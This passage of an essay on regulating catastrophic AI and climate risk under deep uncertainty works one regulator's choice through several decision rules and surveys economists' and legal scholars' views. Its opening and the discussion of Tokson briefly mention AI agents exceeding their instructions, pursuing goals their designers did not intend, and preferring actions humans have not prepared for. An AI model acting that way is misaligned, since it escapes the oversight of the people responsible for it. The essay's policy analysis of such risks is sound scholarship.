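The next pandemic is harder still, because no single label fits all the events that term covers. If we count the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 along with COVID-19, there has been one about every 22 years, which suggests a 69% chance of another within 25 years. But the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people and the 2009 influenza a few hundred thousand, so the record is much less useful for estimating size than frequency. For a deliberately designed pathogen, it is almost useless for estimating either.

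Loss of control over AI is the most ambiguous of the four. Researchers can record and test how often agents exceed their instructions, but they have no agreed model of how such behaviour would grow into a disaster. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims might prefer actions that humans have not imagined and prepared for. Terrorists, unlike asteroids, can also do this, yet insurers still try to price terrorism risk.

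These cases suggest that ambiguity differs from risk only in degree, just as the range of probabilities for Ellsberg's urn could be wider or narrower. Unawareness also comes in degrees, because a list of possible disasters can be nearly complete or barely started. Most dangers people argue about have some well-measured parts and others that rest on judgment. AI catastrophe has unusually few well-measured parts. Climate catastrophe has more, but it shares the least well-measured parts with AI catastrophe.

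Uncertainty about AI may also shrink more slowly than uncertainty about the climate. Sunstein expects many problems to move over time from ignorance to uncertainty and from uncertainty to risk, as climate sensitivity has partly done. But AI researchers have to keep starting again with new models, without the decades that climate scientists have had to study one planet. Touzet and colleagues think that incomplete knowledge will probably remain typical of AI as long as developers build it in the current way, because laboratory tests can't establish how a system will behave elsewhere. Some evidence may even become harder to get. Jackson and colleagues point out that measuring how much AI adds to cyberattacks requires data on attacks made without it, which will become scarce as attackers use AI routinely.

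## Decision rules when probabilities are unknown

A regulator who can't say how likely an AI catastrophe is still has to decide whether developers may release a new system. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices, and different rules can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

Suppose the regulator can let development proceed or restrict it, with these payoffs in arbitrary units of welfare:

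| Action | If AI is safe | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | +40 | −200 |

Restriction loses more than half of the benefits but prevents most of the harm. Let p be the probability that AI is unsafe. The regulator consults the two groups who debated AI risk in 2023, whose final median estimates were 0.12% and 20%, and sees no good reason to exclude any value in between.

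### One decision under seven rules

Expected utility requires a single p. The value of an action a is

EU(a, p) = (1 − p) × (payoff of a if AI is safe) + p × (payoff of a if it is not).

This comes to 100 − 1,100p for proceeding and 40 − 240p for restricting. The two are equal when p is 60/860, or about 7%, so the regulator should restrict if p is higher and proceed if it is lower. This rule is difficult to apply because the regulator has a range for p and must reduce it to one number. The regulator would restrict using the arithmetic mean of the two endpoints, about 10%, but proceed using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), about 1.5%.

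Maximin uses no probabilities at all. The regulator chooses the action a that maximises

min over outcomes s of u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the payoff of a if s happens. The worst payoffs are −1,000 and −200, so the regulator restricts, and would do the same if p were one in a billion.

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, keeps the probabilities but allows a set P of them. The regulator maximises

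min over p in P of EU(a, p).

Both actions do worst when p is 20%. Proceeding is then worth −120 and restricting −8, so the regulator restricts.

Many people find this too gloomy, because the good end of the range counts for nothing. Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to weigh the worst case against the best. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on legal decisions under deep uncertainty, describes the modern version:

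H(a) = α × (lowest EU of a in P) + (1 − α) × (highest EU of a in P).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At the most hopeful estimate, 0.12%, proceeding is worth 98.7 and restricting 39.7. The regulator restricts once α exceeds about 0.35. In this example, that means trusting the worried group 35% and the sceptics 65%, because 20% is the worst case for both actions and 0.12% the best. A regulator who refuses to say how much to trust each group therefore has to answer much the same question when choosing α.

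Smooth ambiguity aversion, from a 2005 paper by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, asks for those weights openly and adds a separate dislike of disagreement between models:

V(a) = Σ w(m) × φ(EU of a under model m).

Here w(m) is the weight on model m, and φ is a rising curve that gets flatter as its input increases, so models that predict bad outcomes count for more than their weight. If φ were a straight line, the rule would be expected utility. Suppose the regulator gives the worried group a weight of only 25%. The average p is then 5%, and under expected utility the regulator proceeds. With φ(x) = −e^(−x/100), proceeding is only as good as a certain loss of 10 and restricting is as good as a certain gain of 25, so the regulator restricts. The weight on the worried group needed to justify restricting falls from about 35% to 12%. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the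 rule comes to maxmin expected utility.

Minimax regret is concerned with how much better one could have done. The regulator minimises

max over outcomes s of [best payoff available in s − u(a, s)].

If AI is safe, restricting falls 60 short of the best choice. If it isn't, proceeding falls 800 short. The regulator restricts.

Robust satisficing gives up looking for the best outcome. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. With a target G, the regulator maximises

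the size of the set of p in P for which EU(a, p) ≥ G.

If the regulator only needs to break even, G is 0. Proceeding meets that target for any p up to 9.1% and restricting meets it for any p up to 16.7%, so the regulator restricts. If G is 30, the limits are 6.4% for proceeding and 4.2% for restricting, so the regulator proceeds. The choice changes when G is about 23.

Leaving aside smooth ambiguity aversion and robust satisficing, each of these rules amounts to comparing some probability with the same 7%:

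| Rule | Probability to compare with 7% | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, geometric mean | 1.5% | Proceed |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.2 | 4.1% | Proceed |
| Expected utility, arithmetic mean | 10% | Restrict |
| Maxmin expected utility | 20%, the top of the range | Restrict |
| Minimax regret | 50%, halfway between 0 and 100% | Restrict |
| Maximin | 100% | Restrict |

### When restriction can fail too

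Maximin works well in this example because restriction has a milder worst case. In practice, if a government restricts careful developers, a careless one abroad may build a system that causes the same disaster. Suppose restriction makes that disaster less likely but can't rule it out, so that the worst payoff from restriction is also −1,000. Maximin then gives no answer, because the two worst cases are equal and the rule doesn't use probabilities. A common tie-breaker compares the next-worst outcomes, which are 100 for proceeding and 40 for restriction. The regulator would therefore proceed, however much restriction reduced the probability of disaster.

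Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, makes this objection using pandemics. Policies can make a terrible pandemic less likely, but none can rule it out, so a policymaker who considers only the worst case has no way to choose among them. For some policies, both adopting and rejecting them risk catastrophe, as with research on new pathogens, which might prevent the next pandemic or cause it.

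Maxmin expected utility still works here, but a regulator who adopted it because the probability of disaster was unknown now has to estimate how much restriction would change that probability. If q is the chance of disaster under restriction, restricting is worth 40 − 1,040q. Proceeding is worth −120 at the top of the range, where the risk is 20%, so restricting is better only if it brings that risk below 15.4%.

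### The case for maximin in AI regulation

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it made sense only when the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and faces alternatives with outcomes nobody could accept. Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy in 2006. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds.

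In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson applies maximin to AI in response to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Tokson argues that when a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, they should choose the policy with the least bad worst case. He saw California's proposed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in that direction.

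Tokson doesn't apply the rule as strictly as he states it. Calling a risk nontrivial requires at least a rough idea of its probability. He also allows that regulation might be unjustified if officials judged the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms, and maximin makes no such exception. He defends the experts' estimates by citing precedents for each step toward extinction, such as AI systems that already pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and by proposing to multiply the estimated probabilities of the steps. Estimates good enough to multiply are also good enough for an expected-utility calculation. His argument does show that imprecision alone is a poor excuse for inaction, a conclusion any of the rules would support when the stakes are high enough.

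AI fits Rawls's second condition least well, which is that the chooser cares little for further gains. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in income, health and safety. He imagines a society facing many hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and many others that are merely very bad, some of them 90% likely. If it spends what maximin requires on the catastrophic ones, it may have nothing left for the rest and end up poor.

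Sunstein thinks maximin is sometimes justified. He advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can answer both questions without probabilities, but they need a scale on which to compare the outcomes. Suppose one option could turn out at +10 or −5 and another at +15 or −6. Maximin requires the first, which is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, as it would if it meant life or death. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the catastrophe would be genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. He also notes that two favourite examples of earlier writers, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

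### Catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis

American agencies usually have to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules, following a White House guide, Circular A-4. In 2022 Phillips-Robins knew of no public assessment that had tried to value regulating hostile or misaligned general AI. He proposed that agencies quantify such risks as far as possible, because any choice, including doing nothing, relies on some view of the odds. He also wanted them to make a separate case in words whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

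The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At that figure, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million. An agency that values a statistical life at $10 million should then prefer this project to a clean-air rule that is certain to save 50 people. But nobody can check a claim that a project reduces the risk by one in a million. Phillips-Robins answers that agencies should be suspicious of such claims. An agency has some prior idea of what such projects achieve, and the noisier a particular estimate is, the more the agency should rely on that prior. In some models, the expected benefit even shrinks as the promised benefit grows.

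Sometimes an agency can avoid the problem with a break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency can adopt it without assigning any probabilities. In the example above, the break-even probability is 7%. That would settle the decision if all the estimates were on the same side of 7%, but they range from 0.12% to 20%.

An agency in that position may be sued. Weisbach describes how the US Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether to list the flat-tailed horned lizard as endangered after scientists had discredited the only method it had for counting the animals. The Service didn't list the lizard, and a court threw out the decision because the Service had no grounds for assuming the population was large. Adrian Vermeule argues that listing the lizard would have been just as arbitrary, and that courts should let agencies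 choose when the evidence doesn't settle the question. An AI regulator would need similar latitude, whether it blocked a model or approved it.

### Jones's estimate of what to spend

The most detailed expected-utility calculation for AI is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones begins by comparing AI with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

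What society should actually spend depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending x, measured as a share of output, according to

r(x) = r₀ × [(1 − m) + m × e^(−kx)].

Here r₀ is the risk without any spending, m is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and k measures how effective the spending is. In his baseline, r₀ is 1%, m is one half, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. People choose x, the share of output to spend each year, by weighing the consumption they give up now against a better chance of enjoying the rest of their lives. The best choice is 15.8% a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result assumes that people place no value on future generations.

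| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of output a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as much as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones then drew 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 2%. Spending at least 1% of output was best in 65.1% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. These are shares of the combinations he chose to consider, so the first figure isn't a 65% chance that such spending is right. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the share in which spending nothing was best fell to 12.8%.

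The two groups in the 2023 debate estimated the risk at 0.12% and 20%. With everything else at the baseline, Jones's equation gives no spending when the risk is below about 0.24%, so it gives none at 0.12%, but at 20% it gives about 46% of output a year. This is only an illustration, because the groups were estimating risk up to 2100 and Jones's model covers a decade, but it shows that the probability still matters when the value of life is high. The result also depends on m and k, for which there is even less evidence than for r₀.

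In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York proposes a cautious version of the model that maximises expected utility under the least favourable probability in a set (maxmin expected utility). If only r₀ is ambiguous, people would spend as if the highest admissible risk were the true one. If they are also unsure whether spending works, the least favourable case is a high risk that money can't reduce, and the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones's own range for m starts at zero, so applying the rule to all his assumptions would eliminate the spending. Whether the rule supports precaution therefore depends on whether people apply it only to the danger or also to the remedy, and the rule doesn't specify which.

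Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals affect both. For comparison, he puts American spending on climate mitigation at 0.6–1.2% of output, close to the 1% that Jones found justified in most of his runs.

### Policies that help at any probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid such calculations. Taken at face value, even a 1% risk of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures, which they think would be unwise on so little evidence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

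In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe many measures as "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Their other proposals involve a tradeoff. Releasing powerful models openly spreads the means of defence and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Limiting who may build such models has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe a compromise would work, and they recommend cautiously promoting openness for now while being ready to change course.

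Suppose a no-regret policy raises the payoffs of proceeding from +100 and −1,000 to +101 and −900. Proceeding with the policy is better than proceeding without it at every p, so nobody needs a probability to adopt it. Restriction is still better once p exceeds 8%, compared with 7% without the policy. No-regret policies are worth having whichever group is right, but this one hardly changes the answer to the question the groups disagree about.

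The requirement that a policy help even if the risk is negligible also excludes any precaution with real downsides. Fire insurance would fail the same test because it wastes money if the house never burns. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that restrictions should meet a stricter standard because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. This argument is about legitimate government, and a person could accept it whatever probability they assign to catastrophe.

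In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute goes further in relying on measures after the fact. Howell argues that risk-management rules presume knowledge of outcomes that nobody has, and recommends insurance and ways of redressing harm when it occurs. This could work well for the lower part of the exceedance curve, but not for a disaster that bankrupts the insurer or leaves nobody to compensate.

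### Ambiguity aversion in climate economics

Climate economists have measured how much a dislike of ambiguity adds to the case for cutting emissions. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) gave equal weight to 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity and applied smooth ambiguity aversion. They used Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate to value a policy designed to keep carbon dioxide at or below twice its pre-industrial level.

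Without ambiguity aversion, the policy was worth the same as a permanent 0.63% rise in consumption. With an ambiguity-aversion parameter of 50, five times the paper's representative value, this rose to 0.76%. The value of a stricter policy, with a limit of 1.5 times the pre-industrial level, rose from 0.09% to 0.25%. These effects are small, and they come from a damage function in which 5°C of warming reduces output by only 6.5%.

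Millner and colleagues then kept the same 20 distributions but substituted one of Weitzman's damage functions, which gives the same loss at 2.5°C (1.7% of output) but a 25% loss at 5°C. The policy was now worth tens of percent of consumption or more, and ambiguity aversion could add a great deal to that. Disagreement about climate sensitivity matters much more if high temperatures are ruinous, and the evidence on damage at those temperatures is very weak. Scientists have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity since 2010, so the same exercise would probably find a smaller effect today.

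Ambiguity aversion doesn't always support stronger action. A person who dislikes ambiguity wants expected utility to differ less from one model to another. Cutting emissions usually reduces these differences, because it helps most in the models with the worst damage. But Millner and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the expected benefit of cutting emissions is less than the cost, and in that case more ambiguity aversion leads to smaller cuts.

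The same reasoning applies to AI. In the example, as p rises from 0.12% to 20%, the expected value of proceeding falls by 219 and that of restricting falls by only 48, so restriction appeals to anyone who dislikes ambiguity. If experts disagreed about whether restriction prevents disasters or hands the technology to careless developers, the spread in expected value could be wider under restriction, and a dislike of ambiguity would then count against it.

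### Likelihoods, ranges and unwelcome information

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious safety problem that the trials missed. Maximin requires regulators to reject it. Economists similarly objected that only infinitely risk-averse people would choose Rawls's rule. Sunstein replies that maximin is for cases without probabilities, so it implies nothing about people's attitude to known risks. This reply works when nothing is known about the probabilities, but Sunstein admits that it fails when officials can at least say that the worst case is very unlikely. Maxmin expected utility is a better answer because it takes such limits on the probability into account.

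However, setting the limits of the range is itself a judgment. Under maxmin expected utility, the regulator in the example restricts if the top of the range is above 7% and proceeds if it is below, whatever the rest of the range looks like. Adding one worried forecaster's estimate to the set can therefore decide the result. Weisbach describes a partial remedy from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which the decision-maker starts from a best guess and takes other models less seriously the further they are from it. This makes the edge of the set less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the best guess and the penalty for distance from it.

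People who dislike ambiguity may even pay to avoid information. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so it is worth $50. Someone tosses the coin out of sight and draws a ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn, where you think the chance of red is between 40 and 60%. They offer to tell you whether the results match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. Either answer would leave the chance of heads anywhere from 40 to 60%, because it would equal the chance of red if the results match and the chance of black if they don't. If you value the ticket at the least favourable probability, it would then be worth only $40, so you would pay up to $10 not to be told.

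You can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand to ignore the answer, but you then have to stick to that plan even if the new range looks worse. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji also built a version of smooth ambiguity aversion in which plans stay consistent over time, but it is hard to use. Millner and colleagues estimated that tracking what people learn about 20 distributions of climate sensitivity would take 59 quantities, too many for ordinary methods.

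Maxmin expected utility has a related defect that matters more for AI policy. It assigns no value to finding out that the danger is small, because it is based only on the worst end of the range. Suppose research could reveal, before the regulator decides, which of the two groups is right. Without the research, the regulator restricts and gets −8 in the least favourable case. With it, the least favourable finding is that the worried group is right, and the regulator again restricts and gets −8. The research therefore seems worthless under this rule. Someone who maximises expected utility and trusts the groups equally would sacrifice up to 29 units for it, and someone who minimises regret, measured in expected payoffs, would sacrifice up to 59.

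Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser think regulators should often seek out uncertainty for this reason. Weisbach summarises their argument with two drugs, one that works half the time and one with an unknown success rate. If every rate is equally likely, a patient who needs two doses should try the unknown drug first, then continue if it works and switch if it fails. This gives 1.08 successes on average, compared with 1 from taking the known drug twice. Charles Manski similarly recommends approving a random share of identical applications, which limits regret and produces evidence. In the AI example, minimising the largest regret this way would mean proceeding in about 7% of cases. But both arguments assume that one failure doesn't end the experiment. Regulators can limit a drug trial's harm by testing on only some patients, whereas an AI system that could kill 800 million people might do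 so even after a limited release.

It is also unclear whether public policy should copy people's dislike of ambiguity. According to Weisbach, a review by Stefan Trautmann and a colleague found that this dislike varies widely with how researchers ask about it. People often show no ambiguity aversion, and may even prefer ambiguity, when the outcome is a loss or is unlikely, and an AI catastrophe is both. Defenders of the cautious rules therefore have to argue that the rules are wise, since Ellsberg's experiments don't show that people would follow them in this case.

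### A defence of settling for good enough

Engineers and policy analysts who work on what they call deep uncertainty mostly use robust satisficing, which aims for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known method, in which analysts simulate a policy in many possible futures, look for those where it fails and then try to repair it. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022), considers whether robust satisficing implicitly depends on probabilities and whether there is any good reason to settle for good enough.

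The worry about probabilities comes from the phrase "widest set of circumstances". Suppose plan A is good enough when p is between 0.12% and 2%, and plan B when p is between 2% and 20%. B's range is almost ten times as wide in percentage points, but A's is wider in ratios, because 2% is about 17 times 0.12% while 20% is only 10 times 2%. Choosing how to measure the set looks much like choosing a prior, as it did for climate sensitivity and the feedback factor.

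*Tough enough?* uses arguments from decision theory and voting theory to support the rule and to choose among versions of it. In the comparison with voting, each admissible model is a voter who approves of every plan that it predicts will be good enough, and the plan with the most approvals wins. Counting votes doesn't require anyone to assign probabilities to the models, and a single extreme model can't determine the result by itself, as it can under maxmin expected utility. The analyst still decides which models get a vote, and ten slight variants of one model would have ten votes.

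Robust satisficing aims only for a good enough outcome, so with a target of zero, it does not by itself distinguish a plan that yields 5 in every model from one that yields 50 in every model. Preferring the better of two equally robust plans easily fixes this. It is harder to say where the target comes from when plans do well in different models, as with the targets of 0 and 30 in the AI example. Analysts can at least show officials how the choice changes with the target. Economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf go further and would have analysts just plot the outcome of each policy under every model, leaving the choice of rule to the officials.

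### Climate and AI with the same inputs

None of these formulas is specific to AI or the climate. If a choice about emissions had the payoffs in the first table and the same range of probabilities, every rule would give the same answer as it does for AI, as long as the regulator kept the same α, φ or target. A regulator who gives the worst case a weight of 0.8 for AI and 0.2 for climate change needs a reason for the difference.

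Real decisions about the two differ because their inputs differ. Suppose evidence had narrowed the range for p to between 1 and 5%, as measurements have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. At 5%, proceeding is worth 45 and restricting 28, so a regulator using maxmin expected utility, or the Hurwicz rule with any α, would now proceed. A regulator applying maximin or minimax regret to the raw payoffs would still restrict, because neither rule responds to evidence about probabilities unless that evidence completely excludes an outcome.

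Maxmin expected utility can be used for both climate change and AI, because it becomes ordinary expected utility when the range of probabilities shrinks to a single number. This removes the need to use expected utility for climate change, where the probabilities are better founded, and a more cautious rule for AI. Applying maxmin consistently would also mean using a wide range for climate catastrophe, since the chance that severe warming would cause societies to collapse is far less certain than the warming itself.
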